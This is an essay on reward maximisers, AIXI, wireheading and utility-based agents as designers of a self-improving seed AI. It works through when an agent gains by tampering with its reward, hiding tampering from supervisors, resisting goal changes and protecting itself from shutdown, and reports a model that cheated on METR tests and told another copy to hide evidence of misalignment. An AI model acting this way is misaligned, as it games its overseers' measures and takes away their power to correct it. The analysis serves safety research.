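# Reward Maximisers, Value Learners, and the Use of AI Tools to Design a Seed AI

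## Agents, goals and self-improving AI

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. A reward maximiser is an agent that tries to maximise the total of a reward signal, a number it receives from outside, often from a person who judges its work. A value learner is an agent that is uncertain what its goal should be and treats the signals it gets from people as evidence about that goal. The two can behave alike for a long time because both respond to people's approval.

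The difference matters most for a seed AI, an initial AI that can improve its own design and so produce much more capable successors. Later systems may keep the first one's aims and have far more power to pursue them. Some proposals would therefore use a value learner to design the seed AI, and would keep the value learner in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits a system's effects on anything outside it. The arguments for and against these proposals draw on a few ideas from decision theory and probability.

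### The cycle of action and observation

The usual model divides the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. At each step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the reward separately, so the environment returns both an observation and a reward at each step. The reward can also be counted as part of the observation. The mathematics stays the same, and the model then also covers agents that receive no reward.

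The interaction history is the full record of an agent's actions and observations up to some moment. After *t* steps it is

*h*ₜ = *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂ … *a*ₜ*o*ₜ

The agent's next action may depend on its entire history, and the next observation may depend on that history plus the action just taken. *Value learners & wireheading* starts the history at the agent's origin, so it includes everything the agent has done or observed. For the sandwich-delivery drone in the same text, the history would contain every turn it has flown and every camera image it has received since it was first switched on.

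In this idealised model, the environment can affect the agent only through observations. A real drone carries its computer on board, so rain, a collision, a person with a screwdriver or the drone's own actions can change the part that chooses what it does.

### Utility and belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), begins his account of goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) with a thermostat. The thermostat turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, which steers the room towards 73, but it has no model of the room. A system with what he calls goal-oriented cognition models both how the world is and how it should be, and chooses actions that it predicts will bring the world closer to how it should be.

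A utility function makes "how it should be" exact by assigning each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is. *U*(*h*) is the utility of history *h*. Utility need not measure pleasure or benefit to the agent. It could be the number of sandwiches that reach a customer.

An agent seldom knows which history an action will lead to. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the histories that could follow, with each one counted in proportion to its probability:

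*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *P*(*h* | *a*) is the probability of history *h* if the agent takes action *a*, and Σ means adding up the products for all histories. Suppose the drone's customer is at the office with probability 0.6 and at home with probability 0.4. A delivery at the office has utility 10, a delivery at home has utility 12 because the flight is shorter, and a missed delivery has utility 0. Flying to the office then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and flying to the home has 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. The drone should therefore fly to the office, even though a successful delivery at home has higher utility.

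The agent uses Bayesian updating to change its probabilities when it observes something new. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies each prior by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the drone's camera shows the customer's car outside the house. The car is there 90 per cent of the time when the customer is at home, and 30 per cent of the time when the customer is at work and has taken the train. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for home and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for work. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.54, gives a probability of two thirds for home and one third for work. Flying to the house now has an expected utility of 8 and flying to the office about 3.3, so the drone should change course, even though its utility function has stayed the same.

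The two rules together also determine the value of information. If the drone can look for the car before choosing a destination, it will fly to the house when the car is there and to the office when it is not. The expected utility of that plan is 0.36 × 12 + 0.42 × 10 = 8.52 (0.42 is the probability that the customer is at work and the car is gone), compared with 6 without looking. A detour to look is therefore worthwhile if it lowers expected utility by less than 2.52. *Embedded Agency* notes the same effect in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward maximiser, which may explore to gain information because it takes future reward into account when choosing actions.

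*Value learners & wireheading* instead treats the drone's problem as uncertainty about its goal. The customer's location determines which utility function is correct, "deliver to the office" or "deliver to the house", and the drone updates its utility function when it learns the location. In a case this simple, the calculation gives the same result whether the uncertainty is about the facts or the goal.

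An agent that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. According to Gizmodo, the British statistician I. J. Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new data could still change his mind. An agent that is uncertain about its goal needs the same precaution, because no amount of human feedback will lead it to the right utility function if that function has a prior of zero.

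Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, recommended both using Bayes' theorem for belief and maximising expected utility for action. He added that a reasoner must also allow for the resources that handling information and theorising use. This qualification is serious because no computer can add up the utilities of every possible history, so the formulas describe which choice would be best but not how a machine could find it.

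### From the intelligence explosion to the seed AI

Good's 1965 paper is better known for the idea that a machine might design other machines. He had already been writing about the consequences for some years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought that whether it led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

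*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketches a plan in which engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

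Good's 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine better than any that people can design would also be better than that one. It would therefore be a better designer, so it could design an even better machine, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would not have to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

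The argument is about what such machines could do, and it does not establish how large each improvement would be. If each one were smaller than the last, or took more resources, progress could continue without end and still level off. In 1962 Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. The argument also does not establish that a machine would use its ability. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times an estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

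Yudkowsky later named a machine that improves itself a seed AI. In an email headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can develop nanotechnology. He added that he was not worried about such a system becoming "a nemesis of humanity".

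In his book-length text of 2001, Yudkowsky takes the danger much more seriously. He defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He thinks the most likely scenario is that a single seed AI becomes superintelligent very quickly and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. If it is not "Friendly", his word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, it could then do unlimited damage. Many readers will doubt his forecast of such a fast takeoff, but Yudkowsky also argues for planning around it as a matter of caution, using the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious designer of goals should likewise assume that the system will change itself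 rapidly and drastically, without human help, and that nobody will be able to switch off a first version that has gone wrong. Readers can accept this as an engineering standard without accepting the forecast.

### Why the first goals matter

A machine that maximises expected utility has a reason to pass its goals on. Suppose its utility function counts sandwiches delivered, and it must choose between two designs for its replacement. Design A has the same utility function and would deliver 1,000 sandwiches. Design B is just as capable, but its utility function counts miles flown, and it would deliver only 50 sandwiches. The machine judges both designs by its current utility function, so it prefers A, however many miles B would fly.

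The same calculation also preserves mistakes in the utility function. If its designers left something out, a successor with the same function leaves it out too, and can do more harm. Yudkowsky's example, which he recalls first hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an AI with the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. A weak machine with this goal would only use some electricity, but the AI in the example turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

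Correcting the goal later may be hard for a related reason. From the machine's point of view, an engineer who wants to change its utility function is proposing to replace design A with design B. Yudkowsky concluded that a system has a motive to resist any change to goals it treats as correct by definition. He proposed giving it goals it can regard as possibly wrong or incomplete, so that learning more about them becomes part of its task. Everyone who hears the Riemann story knows at once that the AI has done something terrible, and he took this as a sign that people already have the missing knowledge. An AI that came to understand it might not need a list of prohibitions.

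A successor will not necessarily inherit a system's goals, however. The system could try to copy them and make an error, which is why Yudkowsky wanted goals to withstand programming mistakes, half-finished changes and bits flipped by radiation. The argument for inheritance also assumes that the machine chooses its successor. If people choose each new design, they can set its goals afresh. How much a successor inherits then depends on how much of the work they leave to the machine.

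In November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI's contribution to the research (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Human researchers remained in control and used it mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

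The case for using a value learner to design a seed AI depends on three questions. The first is what a system should aim at. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes that an advanced AI will have a utility function over states of the world, and sets reward maximisers aside because they may hijack their own reward, but the choice between the two needs closer examination. The second is whether people can use a system with the right kind of aim as a tool to design a different system, while making the decisions themselves. The third is whether such a system should ever act outside a sandbox.

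## Reward maximisers and the AIXI model

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out the ideal case of a reward maximiser, which he called AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he built it from two older theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it has the right probabilities for what will happen next. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities when the agent has been told nothing about its surroundings. Hutter wrote that the agent should receive a reward because people would eventually be part of its environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

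### The formula

At step *t*, AIXI takes the action

*a*ₜ = argmax{*a*ₜ} Σ{*o*ₜ*r*ₜ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ{*q*} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The curly brackets show what each operation ranges over, *r* is the reward, and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. The dots stand for a maximum over actions followed by a sum over observations and rewards, repeated for every step in between. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* gives the formula in nearly this form, and Hutter (2005) explains its terms in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

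Each *q* is a computer program that could be the agent's environment. Given the agent's actions, it computes the observations and rewards that come back. The last sum is over every program that would produce the sequence of observations and rewards under consideration, including everything the agent has observed so far. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight in the sum. That weight is the probability of writing the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Short programs describe simple environments, so AIXI starts out with a preference for simple explanations. It learns by dropping programs from the sum once their output disagrees with what it has observed.

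The middle term, *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ, is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. It is the only part of the formula that represents a preference. If people want the agent to play chess, they might give it a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

The alternation of max and Σ represents a plan that can change as information comes in. The formula maximises over the agent's actions and averages over what the environment might return, which the agent does not control. Suppose only two programs remain. In one, 10 bits long, the left door gives a reward of 1 at every step and the right door gives nothing. In the other, 12 bits long, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program has four times the weight, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With three steps left, an agent committed to the left door would expect a total reward of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. AIXI can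 try the left door and switch to the right one if it gets nothing, so it expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. The order of the operations matters because AIXI chooses its next door after seeing the result of the first.

A designer still has to choose the lifetime *m* and the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine affects each program's length, and therefore its weight.

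### What AIXI is optimal at

By construction, AIXI gets the highest expected reward of any agent when its own weighted mixture of programs supplies the probabilities. It is harder to establish how well AIXI does in its actual environment, and Hutter gave an example to show that no agent can do well in every environment. In one possible world, taking action 0 first leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every later step, and taking action 1 first leads to "hell", a reward of 0 at every later step. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not start out knowing which world it is in has to guess, and in one of the two worlds its guess leads to hell, which it can never leave.

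Hutter could still claim that AIXI was Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter made this claim much less valuable by proving that every policy, even one that never does anything useful, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They also showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on this choice. Laurent Orseau had already proved, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense because it may stop exploring too early.

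*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes an example of one of these failures. It is a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, most of which search a grid for a square that dispenses reward. In one run, Aslanides gave the agent a strong prior belief that the neighbouring squares were traps, where it would lose 5 points at every step for ever. Waiting in the corner lost it only 1 point a step. There were no traps, but the agent never moved, so it never found this out.

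AIXI is also uncomputable, because some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and no general method can tell which ones. According to *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, its actions are "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although in general nobody could tell when it had settled. Hutter designed a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. The algorithm keeps only the programs for which it finds a formal proof that the estimate is never too high, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Choosing each action takes time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^*l* is more than 10³⁰.

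AIXI is therefore a definition to reason with, and nobody can build it. The results against its optimality do not remove the worry about its goal, because that worry applies to any agent that maximises expected reward and is good at finding ways to get it.

### Why a reward maximiser works at cross-purposes to people

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey argues against building such an agent. He starts from the agent's only final goal, which is to maximise its total reward. Everything else it does is a means to that goal. People want clean houses, proofs or medicines rather than a large total in a machine's memory, so they try to reward the agent for producing these things. The agent serves them for as long as doing so is the best way it can find to get reward.

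Dewey also argues that designers can make it difficult for an agent to get reward without serving human goals, but cannot make it impossible. The inventor of a board game can make points depend only on good play, but in the physical world the reward has to pass through things the agent can affect, such as the person who judges its work, the button that person presses, and the memory that stores the number.

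A weak agent does not find another route to reward, or fails when it tries one, but a sufficiently capable agent compares all the routes open to it and takes the one with the highest expected total reward. Dewey concludes that advanced agents of this kind will often work at cross-purposes with people. Taking control of the reward signal or its source is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire.

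Dewey argues that a machine that has set its reward to the maximum still has reason to act. Its goal is the total reward over the future, and it may lose later reward if people disconnect it or the power fails. It therefore keeps acting to protect its future reward, and the people most likely to interfere with that reward are the ones who built the machine.

Hutter considered the problem in 2003 and was less worried about this part of it. He accepted that intelligent agents might increase their reward by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and thought this was true of any intelligence superior to ours. With no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly, but he expected it to resist because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. He compared this restraint to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

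The comparison only partly holds. People who refuse drugs usually care about their health, their work or their families, which the drug would damage. AIXI's only goal is to maximise its total long-run reward, so it would resist tampering only if tampering made that total smaller.

### When tampering pays

Suppose that an agent earns 0.6 reward per step by honest work. It could also tamper with the signal, which takes 3 steps without any reward and then yields 1 per step. Over *n* steps, honest work brings 0.6*n* and tampering brings *n* − 3. Tampering is better when

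*n* − 3 > 0.6*n*, or *n* > 7.5

With 7 steps left, the agent should stay honest, which yields a total reward of 4.2, compared with 4 for tampering. With 8 steps left, it should tamper, which yields 5, compared with 4.8 for staying honest. With 100 steps left, tampering yields 97 and staying honest yields 60.

More generally, if the set-up takes *s* steps and honest work earns *w* per step, tampering yields more total reward than honest work over any period longer than *s*/(1 − *w*) steps. A more capable agent might need only 1 step for the set-up, which would lower the threshold from 7.5 steps to 2.5. It might also do better honest work, which would raise the threshold, but its honest reward would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.87 per step to keep the threshold at 7.5. If honest work could reliably earn the full 1 at every step, tampering would never yield more, but this requires a task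 that the agent can do perfectly and a judge who never marks good work down.

The calculation can also include Hutter's point about survival. Suppose people catch the agent tampering with probability *p*, and it then gets no reward for the rest of its life. With 100 steps left, tampering is worth (1 − *p*) × 97, which is more than 60 as long as *p* is below about 0.38. Even with unlimited steps, a probability above 0.4 would deter it. Good supervision can therefore deter a reward maximiser from tampering, at least while the agent has little control over the supervision. An agent that learns to hide what it is doing lowers *p*, and its supervisors may not notice that the deterrent no longer works.

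Dewey's claim about protecting the supply follows from the same kind of calculation. Suppose the agent has succeeded, and there is a 1 per cent chance after each step that somebody will cut off its reward for good. In a very long life it can expect about 100 more steps of reward, or about 1,000 if it reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent. It should reduce the risk even if it has to give up several hundred steps of reward to do so, and it may not have to give up any, because the reward keeps coming while it works on its defences.

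Aslanides built a wireheading demonstration into AIXIjs. As in his other experiments, the agent moves about a grid looking for the square that dispenses reward, but here another square allows it to change its own sensors. Once it does, every reward it observes is the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, around 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the sensor-changing square is within that range, then stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to that square. Afterwards it has no incentive to do anything useful, since every action brings the same enormous reward.

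The demonstration is only an illustration, because Aslanides put the square in the grid for this purpose and the agent's planner could foresee its effect. It does show that a short planning horizon protects people only when the gain from tampering is modest. In the arithmetic above, an agent that looked six steps ahead would not have tampered, since honest behaviour earned 3.6 and tampering earned 3. When tampering offered 10¹⁶, six steps were more than enough to make it worthwhile. The agent in the grid also became idle, because nothing in that world could take its reward away and so no action was better than any other. Its idleness is therefore not evidence against Dewey. If the grid had contained a person who could reset the sensors, the agent would have had a reason to act.

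### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's formula keeps the usual model's separation of agent and environment, so the computation that chooses the actions happens outside every program in the sum. The programs are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain a full copy of it either. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* mentions that AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws a more reassuring conclusion, that an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware and so may never become superintelligent.

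AIXI cannot represent a rewrite of its own code, but it can represent wireheading that works by tampering with its reward signal. That signal comes from outside the agent, and the camera, the judge and the wire are all parts of the environment. AIXI can therefore consider a program in which bribing the judge produces high rewards, and plan with it as it would with any other hypothesis about the world. The special square in AIXIjs is a similar case, since it changes what the agent receives but not its rule for choosing actions.

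AIXI could learn some kinds of self-protection. For example, it could learn that rewards stop when a certain person enters the room, and act to keep that person out. It would have more trouble learning about its own destruction, because it cannot experience dying until it is too late to use the experience. The formula does have a rough stand-in for death, since programs that stop producing output add nothing to the expected reward. Hutter thought an autonomous robot would need some built-in ability to stay alive, because a robot with a nearly empty battery may work perfectly until it suddenly stops.

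The objection is strong against AIXI as a model of a seed AI, because a seed AI has to understand and change its own design. It is less reassuring about the machines people might actually build. Their computers are part of the world, and engineers who want the machines to maintain and improve themselves will try to give them self-models. An agent that had a self-model and still aimed at reward would have the one thing AIXI lacked to do everything Dewey describes.

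### Whether training by reward produces an agent that seeks it

A more serious objection is that what holds for AIXI may not hold for systems that learn. AIXI is a reward maximiser because its decision rule selects actions that maximise expected total reward. In most reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the reward after the system has acted to adjust the system's parameters, making the computations that led to a high reward more likely to happen again. A system trained this way need not have reward as a goal.

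Alex Turner (2022) made this case in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. If trainers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it pick up the rubbish, which could be an attraction to rubbish or to tidy floors. The robot gets no reinforcement for pressing its own reward button unless it presses the button during training. If it has acquired other goals by then, and can foresee that pressing the button would change them, it has a reason not to press it. Turner concludes that advanced systems trained in this way will probably not come to value reward above all else, and that researchers are wrong to treat a reward function as the trained system's utility function.

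Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. An agent that plans under uncertainty has a reason to test which is right, for example by putting paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

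The test can be worth making even if the agent strongly favours the box hypothesis. In the earlier example, the agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step for honest work. Suppose it loses one step's reward if the test fails and gains 0.4 at each of the 100 steps, or 40 in all, if the test succeeds. Testing then raises its expected reward if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5 per cent. Cohen and his colleagues therefore assume that an advanced agent is unlikely to have a large built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. They also assume that the agent gives up little reward by experimenting, and that it is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment. Once it has learnt that its reward depends on the camera, it has Dewey's reasons to keep people away from the camera.

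The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cohen and his colleagues describe what follows if an agent plans to get reward and is uncertain where the reward comes from. Turner doubts that ordinary training produces such an agent. His argument is a good reason not to infer an agent's goal from the training method alone, but it does not show that training cannot produce a reward seeker. A system that can model its own training might do well on many different tasks by working out what the grader will reward, and training would then strengthen that habit like any other that works. The system's design also matters a lot, because a system that searches through plans and scores them by predicted reward is much closer to AIXI than one that simply produces its next action.

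This became a practical question in 2025, when David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience instead of from human data. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and the user's feedback would adjust which measurements count. Silver and Sutton see this feedback as a safeguard because, if an agent began to do harm in pursuit of a badly chosen measure, signs of human concern could change the reward before the harm became serious.

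Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). If expressions of satisfaction determine the reward, a capable agent can obtain them by deceiving or coercing the user, and has a reason to prevent corrections that would interfere with this. Feedback works as long as the agent cannot control the person giving it. Byrnes thinks the proposal would produce agents with no real concern for people's welfare, and that nobody yet has a reward function that would avoid this.

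Byrnes's criticism applies even if Turner is right about reward. An agent that has learnt to want satisfied users, or only the words "I am satisfied", can still get more of what it wants by manipulating people than by helping them, even though reward is not its final goal. Silver and Sutton's safeguard could catch many mistakes in weaker systems, where the user notices the harm and the agent cannot stop the correction. But it gives no reason to expect the same with an agent clever enough to control what the user notices.

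### Systems that game their scores

Trained models do exploit the way people score them, and by 2026 they did it often enough to spoil a measurement. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

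METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. It counted as cheating any case in which the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

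| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR said it changed no conclusions as a result of that review.

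These results support part of Dewey's argument, because the task designers meant the score to follow successful programming and a capable system found other ways to raise it. But the results do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol has reward as its final goal. A test score is not the reward signal from training, and a high score in METR's evaluation need not bring the model any reward. A reward seeker might still cheat there if it mistook the test for training or could not tell the two apart. But Turner's account explains the same behaviour without that goal. If exploits sometimes earned a high reward during training, training would have made them more likely, and the habit would have carried over to the test. The model might also aim to pass tests for their own sake, or to finish the user's task with too little regard for the rules.

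METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Such an effect would fit either a habit that only some situations trigger or a reward seeker that treats the wording as a clue to what graders will accept. Researchers could better distinguish the possible goals by giving a model a task in which the honest solution, the highest visible score and the largest training reward each require a different action, and seeing which it chooses across many unfamiliar settings. Even then, a model that recognised the experiment might choose whatever it expected the researchers to approve of.

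A supervisor would see the difference mainly when new opportunities appear. A model that only has a habit of exploiting test software may do nothing when it meets a new way to control its reward, while an agent that aims at reward would look for such control and use it. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 make this a practical concern too, though their motives are just as hard to establish.

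METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed far less of this behaviour, because that model might have learnt to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. If trainers penalise only the cheating they detect, a model can raise its reward by cheating less or by hiding it better, and trainers cannot tell from the score alone which it has learnt.

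## Replacing reward with a utility function

Dewey's first step away from these problems was to replace the reward total in AIXI's formula with a fixed utility function of the whole interaction history. He called the result an observation-utility maximiser:

*a*ₜ = argmax{*a*ₜ} Σ{*o*ₜ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ} *U*(*h*ₘ) × Σ{*q*} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Here *h*ₘ is the complete history at the end of the agent's life. The programs and their weights are unchanged, but nobody has to send the agent a reward any more. It calculates the utility of each possible history itself, using a rule its designers wrote before switching it on. A delivery drone of this kind might count the times its camera has shown a customer taking a sandwich. It would gain nothing by pressing the customer's "satisfied" button, because the button is not part of its utility function.

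A reward maximiser is a special case of a utility maximiser, since *U* could add up the rewards in the history. The change therefore widens the choice of goals, and whether it makes an agent safer depends on the function the designers choose. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely the one that takes its highest value whenever the agent's latest action fits that behaviour. They think the main advantage over reward is that a utility function can take the agent's own actions into account.

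### Why the agent keeps its utility function

An agent that calculates its own utility can seemingly get a high score just by rewriting the calculation. Everitt and his colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent has ten games left and its present function counts wins. It would win seven games if it kept that function. With the new one it would have no reason to play well, and would win one. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it compares these futures, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

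| Agent | Function it judges the future by | Later play it predicts after the change | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Makes no difference | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The same as before | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Much worse | 7 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. In the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent does not realise that the change will affect how it plays, so it has no preference and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, because the change would lead to six fewer wins.

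Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when that is a strict improvement. Everitt and his colleagues proved, without that condition, that every later version of a realistic agent acts as well as the first version would have, judged by the original utility function. The designers do not have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless improvements such as speeding up its code.

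The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, and the paper that proves it calls the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". It is most useful as a specification for engineers, who must build an agent that predicts how a change would affect it and judges the result by its current goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows the effect of every change it could make, which no real system does. It also doesn't cover changes that people make to the agent, and a realistic agent would resist its designers' corrections too.

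The chess agent could also leave its utility function unchanged and alter the chess program to report a win after every game. The theorem does not cover this option.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this option with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which stands for anything that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that is a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the output to the agent. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but it can find out by exploring.

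Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to different future times. Their reinforcement-learning agent is AIXI's kind of reward maximiser. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, and each step up to a fixed horizon counts equally. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, and honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box once

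*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

The agent needs to be about 71 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.6 per step, and about 95 per cent sure if it earns 0.95. Exploration can make the agent more than 95 per cent sure.

Small trained systems can fail in much the same way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes reinforcement learners with a bounded reward that imitates satiation. In a puzzle called DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded when the agents could not tamper with the reward, and 2 of 80 succeeded when they could. In another puzzle, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none, although the researchers had expected six. The researchers gave the agents a ready-made tampering action, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a system would discover one for itself. It does suggest that limiting the size of the reward is not enough to stop an agent from tampering with it.

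The goal-seeking agent matters more for Dewey's proposal because it has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations satisfy a goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose that three suitable observations would satisfy the goal, and that the box can supply them in three steps, while producing them without it takes ten. The box is then the better choice if the agent assigns its existence a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent that uses the box keeps its utility function intact but feeds it false observations.

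The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It also uses the box, because it can program the box to show something monotonous.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the delusion box to deceive itself. Its utility is the negative of the prior probability of its history, measured at one point in the future. A history has a low prior probability when few possible environments would have produced it, so this agent looks for observations that rule out as many environments as possible. It can learn little from the output of its own program beyond the fact that it lives in a world with a delusion box, so it has to observe the world to learn more. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

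They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is a strange recommendation if the agent is supposed to do anything for people, since its utility function assigns value only to information. Hibbard objected that the function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want to build.

Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, and in the special case they analysed, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. This supports Dewey's expectation that a successful wireheader would keep acting to protect its supply of reward. The agent can still detect threats because it falsifies only its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking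 and prediction-seeking agents must falsify those observations to use the box, which stops them from seeing threats. A goal-seeker might therefore try to make itself safe first, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

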